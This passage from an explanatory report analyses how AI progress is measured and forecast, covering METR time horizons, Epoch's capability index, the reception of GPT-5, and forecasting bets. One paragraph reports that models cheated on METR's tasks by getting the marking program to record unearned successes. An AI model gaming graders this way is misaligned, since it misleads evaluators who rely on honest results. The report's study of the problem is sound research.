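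Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, estimated the size of this effect by comparing seven models' horizons on the two versions. A model with twice another's horizon on the original tasks had about 2.3 times its horizon on the new ones, so each doubling on the original version corresponds to an estimated 1.206 doublings on the new one. Dividing the old doubling times by 1.206 gives 137 and 90 days, close to METR's 131 and 89. Most of the difference between the two versions' doubling times therefore comes from the change in scale. The estimate is based on only seven models, and its interval runs from 1.02, which would mean almost no change in scale, to 1.39.

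METR acknowledges that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition", and thinks the newer collection is better. That may be right, since having more long tasks makes it possible to measure strong models more precisely. But there is no natural collection of software tasks to sample from, so there is no true doubling time that both versions are estimating.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as a test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 346 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes. Starting from Sonnet's horizon, a model released on that date would have a horizon of 3.2 hours if the doubling time were 207 days, 6.2 hours if it were 131 days, and 15 hours if it were 89 days. METR measured Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, a 12-fold rise, or one doubling every 97 days.

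The result is a real test of only the 207-day rate. That was METR's headline figure in March 2025, and the result was nearly four times as high as it implied. METR published the other two rates a week before Opus 4.6 came out and had fitted them to models released after Sonnet, so they are partly based on the rise they appear to predict.

METR also corrected its calculations in March 2026, between the two measurements, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. Sonnet's 60-minute figure comes from the January table, which predates the correction. If that figure were also lowered by 20%, the rise would be 15-fold and the doubling time 89 days, still faster than the slower forecast.

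The bigger problem is that METR's measurement of Opus 4.6 is imprecise. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. The interval includes the predictions of 6.2 and 15 hours but not 3.2. The 207-day rate barely fits if Sonnet is given the top of its own interval, 106 minutes, which leads to a prediction of 5.6 hours. For that to be right, METR's tasks would have to make Opus 4.6 look better than it is and Sonnet look worse. Kwa and colleagues say that errors tend to run in the same direction for every model, because an unusually easy set of tasks helps them all.

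A test over a shorter period doesn't show which of the three rates is right. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. From there, the three rates predict horizons of about 7, 8 and 9½ hours for Opus 4.6, all within the interval. There is good evidence that horizons grew faster in 2025 than the long-run trend, but poor evidence on whether growth sped up again that winter. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) also thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

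### Does human time measure difficulty?

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had objected in 2025 to ranking tasks by how long they take people. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praised how carefully METR had built its tasks, one of which takes an expert nearly 24 hours, but called the premise flawed. The objection is reasonable, because a computer can type out a long list almost instantly when a person would need hours, and models fail on some questions that people can answer in seconds.

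On METR's tasks, though, Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes humans accounts for about 83% of the variation in models' average success rates. So the premise is roughly true of the tasks METR chose, whether or not it holds in general.

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In October 2026, two Berkeley statisticians dropped that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). They estimated the shape of the relation from data on 228 tasks and 26 models, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier. Their curves predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

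Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks get steadily harder for models as the time they take humans increases, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. A 25-minute task is barely harder for a model than a three-minute one, so a small improvement can be enough for a model to advance through the whole range. They conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

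This affects the argument about starting years. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and o1 had reached 40 minutes by December. Models crossed most of the flat stretch in 2024, which probably made that year's progress look faster than it was and the 89-day doubling time too short. The test with Opus 4.6 still gives a doubling time of 97 days, and it avoids this problem because Sonnet had already passed 30 minutes.

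Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential rise itself. They point out that METR does not use release dates to estimate horizons, so its method does not force the estimates to follow an exponential trend.

### The people behind the human times

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin complained that METR had based its human times on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. His complaint has some support in the data. On the two sets of longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR used only the successful ones to set a task's length. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in the newer collection had no valid human time, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

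In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed more. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

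A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. It would move the date of the one-month horizon, in either direction, by about eight months at the 207-day rate and three and a half months at the 89-day rate. The choice between those rates moves the date much more. Witkin's objection therefore weakens claims about what a given model can do today more than it weakens the trend. Given the evidence about doubling times, he goes too far in thinking that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

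ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, though METR has the data to do so. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the times they took are misleadingly short. METR's estimates of the newest models' horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's figure.

### Tidy tasks

A computer scores every task in the original collection, so each must have a clear goal and a checkable answer. Witkin lists other ways the tasks differ from a job, several taken from METR's own paper. The model does not deal with other people or agents, rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and seldom faces a mistake it cannot undo. Almost all the tasks also involve software. Kwa and colleagues accept that horizons can differ by a large factor between fields, so a model that can complete 12-hour programming tasks may not be able to complete 12-hour bookkeeping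 tasks.

METR responded to the complaint that its tasks were too tidy by scoring the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. But they improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half, and METR found no sign of a plateau on the messier half. This response is limited because even the messier tasks are marked automatically, so they are a mild version of what Witkin had in mind.

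In another experiment, METR tested models on real changes to its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to make these changes as the code's maintainers, because they first had to learn the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times. A one-hour horizon may therefore correspond to only 3 to 12 minutes of work by an employee who knows the system. An employer who uses the chart to estimate how much of that employee's day a model can take over will expect far too much.

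### The tasks run out

Like other benchmarks, METR's tasks became saturated. As models began to pass nearly everything, the intervals grew.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
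| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is much farther from the estimate than the lower limit is, because many tasks could have shown that its horizon was below five hours but few could have shown that it was below 60 hours.

In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Marcus replied that the tasks were too short only for people who accepted a 50% success rate. At an 80% success rate, Mythos's horizon was about four hours, well within the range METR could measure. He was right that METR could keep measuring the 80% horizon for a while, but if that horizon doubled every few months, it would reach the same limit within a year.

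Cheating further complicated the measurements. A model cheats on these tests when it gets the marking program to record a success without doing the task as intended. METR had already rewritten or removed tasks that made this easy. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model's estimated horizon still depended on how such attempts were scored. The strictest method gave 11.3 hours, slightly less than the horizon of a model from February. A more lenient method gave 71 hours, and the most lenient gave over 270 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work.

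After that, people had to infer the horizons of new models from other measures. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used an Anthropic index to estimate a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. One Useful Thing mentions studies that suggest 17 weeks or more. These estimates are too far apart to be much use in planning a product or a data centre.

METR's ceiling was a problem for the whole field because few others keep a comparable series. In his audit of the public evidence to August 2026, Costa collected 71 quantitative results of the kind that forecasters use, and 52 came from METR. Those 52 are two horizons for each of 26 closed models. None of the 35 open-weight models in his sample had a horizon, and only seven models had both a horizon and a published estimate of training compute. That is too few to work out how long a horizon a given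 amount of compute produces, which is what an investor in chips would most like to know. Costa stresses that the 52 results are not independent confirmations, since they all come from one set of tasks and a flaw in those tasks would affect them all.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR published a new set of tests on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) focuses on skills that matter for AI research, which its full title describes as getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially.

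Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are better evidence on the objection that METR's tasks are too tidy than the earlier comparison of messy and less messy software. However, the result on test designs would be more informative if we knew what share of human designs the same staff would have accepted.

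Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether a choice, such as a new research direction, was right. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long urged caution about AI forecasts, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

### Real work at OpenAI and Google

The laboratories have begun to publish success rates on their own staff's work rather than only on tasks designed as tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents completed rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

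The technology writer Ramez Naam used figures of this kind to attack the time-horizon chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, models manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. The four hours that METR measured for Mythos is 15 times the OpenAI figure. The difference between contractors and maintainers could explain a gap of that size, but OpenAI's agents in October should have been better than Mythos, so some of the gap probably has another cause.

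Naam also argues that the 80% horizon is growing far more slowly on real work than on the benchmark. OpenAI's figures bear him out, but they show something else at 50%. If one fits METR's curve to the two groups of tasks, placing each at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the results are roughly these:

| OpenAI's agents | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 50 minutes | 13 minutes |
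| October 2026 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% column extends well below the two-hour tasks that OpenAI reported, so it is only a rough guide. By these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate since 2023, while the 80% horizon barely moved, although the two had risen together in METR's tests. Between March and October, agents became much more useful to researchers who can immediately see a failure and restart the agent, but researchers who need it to be right the first time could hand over only slightly longer tasks.

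## August 2025: the reception of GPT-5

METR's chart reached investors and people who follow AI closely, but most ChatGPT users judged progress by the models OpenAI gave them. They had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. AP News' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* (2025) described the launch as a test of whether generative AI was advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau. Within about two weeks, much of the press had concluded that it was hitting a plateau.

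### What OpenAI promised and what it released

Altman had encouraged high expectations. In January he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and just before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in Star Wars. At the launch he compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-4o to a college student, and called GPT-5 "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5, a new flagship AI model with high accuracy* (2025) reports that he also called it "a major upgrade over GPT-4o". Comparing it with GPT-4o made the improvement look larger, because GPT-4o was 15 months old and OpenAI had released a much stronger reasoning model, o3, in April.

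OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a single system that answers some questions quickly and reasons longer about others, so users no longer had to pick a model from a menu. Everyone received it, including free users. According to HotHardware's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5, A Smarter, Faster AI With A Unified Agent System*, it replaced GPT-4o in every tier of ChatGPT, so people who liked GPT-4o suddenly lost access to it.

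### How users and traders took it

About 3,000 users petitioned for an older model, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. *GPT-5 failed the hype test* says that people who used the chatbot for emotional support found the new one austere and distant. A more capable model can easily draw this complaint, since it is about manner. Other users found plain mistakes. When asked to label a map of the United States, GPT-5 produced states called "New Jefst" and "Krizona". Altman admitted that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch.

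On the day GPT-5 came out, an AI researcher quoted in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (Krietzberg, 2025) said the model would be better than its predecessors but was "a disappointment relative to what people were expecting".

Traders on the prediction market Polymarket were betting on which company would have the best AI model at the end of August. Within the hour, OpenAI's chance fell from 75% to 14%. The fall meant that traders now expected a competitor to be ahead, but they could still have expected models in general to keep improving.

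### Marcus and Newport

Marcus called the model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" in *GPT-5*, an essay he published two days after the launch. He thought it was barely better than Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a month earlier, and noted that it did worse on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. He also cited a new Arizona State University study that found that models' step-by-step reasoning broke down on problems unlike their training data. He had reported the same weakness in the neural networks of 1998, and concluded that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. He conceded that GPT-5 might be a moderate improvement and that he had been wrong to expect OpenAI to save the name for something remarkable.

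In the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. In his comparison, larger pretraining runs had produced a sedan in GPT-3 and a sports car in GPT-4. He argued that when larger runs stopped bringing such gains, the laboratories turned to post-training, and that no amount of it would turn a Camry into a Ferrari. Newport accepted that GPT-5 wrote better code, but thought such gains were narrow, like those of a software update.

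Newport also asked sceptics how large the business would become. Ed Zitron, a technology analyst, said generative AI was a $50 billion market, and Marcus said perhaps $100 billion. A year later Anthropic's annualized revenue alone was above $65 billion, so Zitron's figure was much too low. Newport's milder prediction, that programming would change dramatically while most people used AI for limited tasks, has held up better.

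In *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, Marcus welcomed Newport's essay and wrote that he had seldom seen opinion reverse so quickly. But he distinguished sceptical press coverage from a change in investors' opinion large enough to deflate a bubble.

### The fall in AI shares

Shares in AI companies fell on 19 August. Nvidia lost about 3.5% and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, about 9%. Commentators pointed to two pieces of news. Altman had told reporters a few days earlier that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and had compared the mood to the dot-com bubble. *The GenAI Divide*, a report from MIT's NANDA project, had found that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots brought no measurable return.

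The MIT researchers had studied companies in the first half of 2025, so the failed pilots used older models and were not evidence against GPT-5. Altman was talking about share prices, which can be too high even when the technology is improving. Nvidia's shares had also barely moved in the days after the launch, when the bad reviews appeared. GPT-5 may still have made investors more willing to believe bad news. Landymore says in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* that the launch revived worries about a bubble. But nobody can separate that effect from the others in one day's trading.

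### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

In August 2025, people arguing about GPT-5 cited single benchmarks and screenshots of its mistakes. In October, Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts GPT-5 on the same scale as o3 and GPT-4.

The index combines 41 benchmarks using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which was written with researchers from Google DeepMind. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. If the models that do well on one benchmark mostly fail another, the second must be harder, and the same score on it should count for more. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test by using the results of other models that took both tests.

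Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

p = σ(α × (C − D))

p is the expected score, C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that METR also uses. When capability equals difficulty, the model should score 50%. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the benchmark results, without using release dates or compute. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

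Two of Epoch's benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, the grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. Putting the three models' index scores into the formula gives these expected results:

| Model | Index score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 2% | 18% |
| o3 | 147.1 | 59% | 53% |
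| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 72% | 59% |

GPT-5 scored 13 percentage points higher than o3 on one benchmark and six points higher on the other. People who looked at different benchmarks in August could therefore disagree in good faith about whether GPT-5 was much better.

A single score makes sense only if models that do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI checked this on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. Benchmarks in different subjects correlated nearly as strongly as those in the same subject. But Epoch AI warns that developers can train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index overrate their models.

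Epoch says that a 10-point gain on the index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability* argues that this spacing comes from the statistical model, so equal gains in points need not be equal gains in capability, just as a rise in IQ from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. METR's time horizons offer a rough check because they use a natural unit, time. They also rose modestly from o3 to GPT-5 and enormously from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

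### Small step or large step

On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 2.9 points above o3, which was less than four months old, and 23.8 points above GPT-4. Epoch recalculates every score when new results arrive, and in another edition the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4 is 24.2 points. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored about 13 points below GPT-4, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 that had amazed people, although scores for models that old are uncertain.

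Users experienced the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as several smaller steps, because OpenAI and its competitors had released better models in between. OpenAI's o3 had already delivered 88% of that gain before GPT-5 arrived. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a company that releases a model every four months improves by fewer than five points each time, while one that waits 29 months improves by 34. The larger jump will surprise customers more, even though both companies have progressed at the same rate.

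Even so, the critics were partly right. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, GPT-5 should have scored 4.3 points higher than o3, but it scored only 2.9 points higher. The uncertainty in o3's score is large enough to explain the shortfall. Compared with o3-pro, a version of o3 that reasons for longer and came out in June, GPT-5 gained 2.5 points in 58 days, slightly faster than the trend. The evidence is consistent with GPT-5 roughly matching the trend, which was far less than Altman had led people to expect.

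Someone who had used only GPT-4o should have noticed a bigger change, of about 21 points. But the index measures GPT-5 when it reasons, and the new system often answered quickly instead. In a later pair of models, the quick version scored about 15 points lower on Epoch's index, with GPT-5.5 at 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Instant at 143.6. Many people who called GPT-5 disappointing may have been judging quick answers.

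### GPT-5 as a test of scaling

In a radio interview carried by NSPR (2025), Newport said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had followed the 2020 scaling curve, but that progress had since fallen behind it. GPT-5 would be evidence of this only if OpenAI had trained it with much more compute than earlier models. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably used less compute than for GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation.

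Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Epoch estimates, very roughly, that the methods behind reasoning models let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. It supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train, or $202 million in total. With the new methods, OpenAI could match it for $22 million, with $20 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training.

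OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning takes many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs good training problems that people must design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch counts only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

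If Epoch is right, GPT-5 is weak evidence about what a much larger training run would have achieved. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI's choice is itself evidence, because the company would have paid for another hundredfold increase in pretraining if it had expected the results to justify the expense. Epoch partly concedes this when it says that post-training offered better returns at the time. But a developer may choose the cheaper of two methods even when both would still improve its model.

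Gains that required little extra compute could not last long. Epoch cites an estimate that laboratories could increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. At that rate, reasoning training that began at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months, and any further increase would add heavily to total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The forecast was probably correct, since OpenAI has credited GPT-6 Astra partly to large bets on pretraining and its pretraining loss fell sharply in 2026, but outsiders do not know how much compute Astra used.

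### November 2025 and after

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November. It scored 153.1 on Epoch's index, 3.1 points above GPT-5. Marcus had predicted that GPT-5 would lead for no more than a couple of months, and on this index OpenAI had led for a little over three. Landymore writes that Gemini 3 restored some faith in the industry and that people began to doubt OpenAI instead. Buntz (2025) writes in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* that Altman declared an internal "code red". OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December and reported that it scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test on which Marcus had criticised GPT-5's performance four months earlier.

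Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed modern neural networks, still saw "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall", which could cause a financial crash. He considered it the less likely outcome. The best scores on the index kept rising:

| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
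| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

From GPT-5 to Astra, the best score rose by about 16 points a year. In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a difficult coding test, compared with Astra's 65.5%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

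GPT-5 appeared during a period of unusually fast progress. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, and METR's time horizons also began growing faster in 2024. People who thought progress had plateaued before then had some reason to, because the best score rose by only 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024.

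*General capability* gives a reason to be cautious about this acceleration: models influence which benchmarks people write. Since 2024, laboratories have trained models heavily on problems that a computer can mark. If benchmark designers favour similar problems, the average benchmark score will rise faster than the models' ability at work that is hard to mark.

### Are higher scores more useful?

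Marcus told Newport that he did not hear many companies saying the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024, even though the new ones scored better. The index cannot be used to check whether they were more useful, and some changes that users thought important have had little or no effect on its best score. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, no higher than GPT-5, yet it was one of the models that convinced many programmers that coding agents had begun to work. According to *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Karpathy considered Claude Fable 5 a comparable step, but it raised the best score by less than a point. Users can also fail to notice improvement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends that model for very hard or long tasks but says that for most everyday purposes it is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5.

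Tests that resemble paid work support Marcus's view more than exams do. In June 2026 the software company Cognition introduced FrontierCode, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, not just whether it runs. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours building each task. *Claude Fable 5, or Mythos for the masses* reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on the main set and 13.4% on the hardest part. Anthropic had reported 80.9% for the older Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Stricter marking explains only some of the difference, because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder.

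On the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether an AI agent's work on a real freelance project is good enough for a client to accept. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, so Marcus's complaint was fair that year. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports success rates of 41.3% for that model and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. These are the developer's own figures, and Fable 5.2 still fails on most projects, but they suggest that the gains now extend well beyond exams.

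Employers and investors care about what people finish and use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI tools had raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases had risen by only 30% and downloads had not risen to match. Programmers still have to review the code and decide when a product is ready, and users have limited time for new software. The models had clearly become more useful for writing code by then, but most of that gain had not yet reached users.

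## Wagers and forecasting tournaments, 2021 to 2026

Since 2021, researchers, professional forecasters and some critics of AI have given probabilities for what models would do by a certain date, and a few have bet money on their predictions. By contrast, few of the people who praised or dismissed GPT-5 in August 2025 had said beforehand what result would prove them wrong.

To be scored later, a forecast needs a dated claim, a rule for deciding whether the claim came true, and a probability. In a wager, the odds indicate the probability. A person who risks $1 to win $4 breaks even if they are right 20% of the time, so taking the bet implies they think their chance of winning is at least 20%.

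People who predict AI progress most often leave out the rule for deciding whether they were right. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls this the old prediction with a later date. *2025 in AI predictions* rates a similar claim by Musk "mostly false" but notes that models' uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars, which would have required them to agree on a test, but Musk did not respond.

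### Steinhardt's contest on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to how accurate their probabilities are. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems Steinhardt's group had released. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do.

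For June 2022 the forecasters expected 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reports results of 50.3% and about 68%, both far out in the tails of the forecasters' predictions. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video benchmark, but somewhat slower on a test of whether models still recognise pictures altered to fool them.

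Timing partly explains the size of the MATH surprise, because the record-setting result from Google's Minerva model came out on the day the forecasts resolved. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The group had given only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50% by then, and Minerva passed 50% four years early.

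The misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, guessed that without the limit, the MMLU result would have had a 40% chance of falling inside his 90% range. He did not think removing the limit would have brought the MATH result inside his range.

A year later the best MATH score was 69.6%, and this time some forecasters did well. Steinhardt found in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the result was close to the middle of his published forecast. He ranked himself about level with Metaculus, a site that combines its members' probabilities, and ahead of the Hypermind forecasters, who had badly underestimated MMLU again. The final Metaculus median for MATH was too high, at 76.3% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*).

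Six weeks after the 2023 deadline, researchers reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run code had scored 84.3% on the benchmark. A reader asked whether the result should count, and one of the benchmark's creators said no because the rules did not allow calculators. Many competition problems become easy when a program can try a thousand possible answers.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

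In November 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how abruptly AI would advance. They looked for a disagreement that events would settle soon, and the clearest they could find was over when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest in which the world's best school students have two days to write proofs for six problems. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that this would happen in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, and they staked only their reputations on the bet.

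Yudkowsky and Christiano began with the terms of an existing competition, the IMO Grand Challenge, which required developers to publish the program's code before the contest. Yudkowsky thought this rule could make a capable AI fail for a foolish reason, so he stood by his estimate only for an AI's technical ability to win gold. Christiano later set out his conditions in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Someone had to announce credibly that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for a gold medal. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language but would get no partial credit.

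That July OpenAI announced that an experimental reasoning model had reached gold-medal level. According to the announcement, quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or the internet. Google also reported a gold. Christiano confirmed that the event had happened, and the Manifold market resolved to yes.

Professional forecasters had been even more doubtful than Christiano. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were subject experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records on general questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts put the probability of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8.6%, and the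 superforecasters put it at 2.3%.

Early traders on Manifold, which uses play money, were much closer. In 2022 one user found the market at 58% and bet it down to 40%, which he thought was "a steal".

### How much one result proves

A reader who thought in 2022 that Christiano and Yudkowsky were equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one, because he gave an AI winning gold twice the probability that Christiano did. The reader's confidence in Yudkowsky would rise from 50% to 67%. A reader who had favoured Christiano by three to one should still favour him, but by three to two. If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

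A result that doubles the odds is modest evidence, and Christiano thought it might be reasonable to shift them by less. Neither man had studied the question carefully, and Christiano had never worked on programs that prove theorems. He thought people would learn more from the result about AI than about the two of them. He wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

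Forecasters often use the Brier score to compare predictions, with lower scores being better. The score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Forecaster | Probability of gold | Brier score, given gold | Score if there had been no gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
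| Christiano | 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Tournament's AI experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |
| Someone who always says 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have beaten all the others, which is why forecasters average scores over many questions. Yudkowsky also scored poorly in absolute terms, since he too thought that gold probably wouldn't happen. Christiano may have made the better forecast and been unlucky, because a single outcome cannot rule out that the real chance in 2021 was below 12%, halfway between the two men's numbers.

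### The tournament's other questions

The tournament is a broader test. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four on AI progress of this kind. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
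| Gold at the IMO by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

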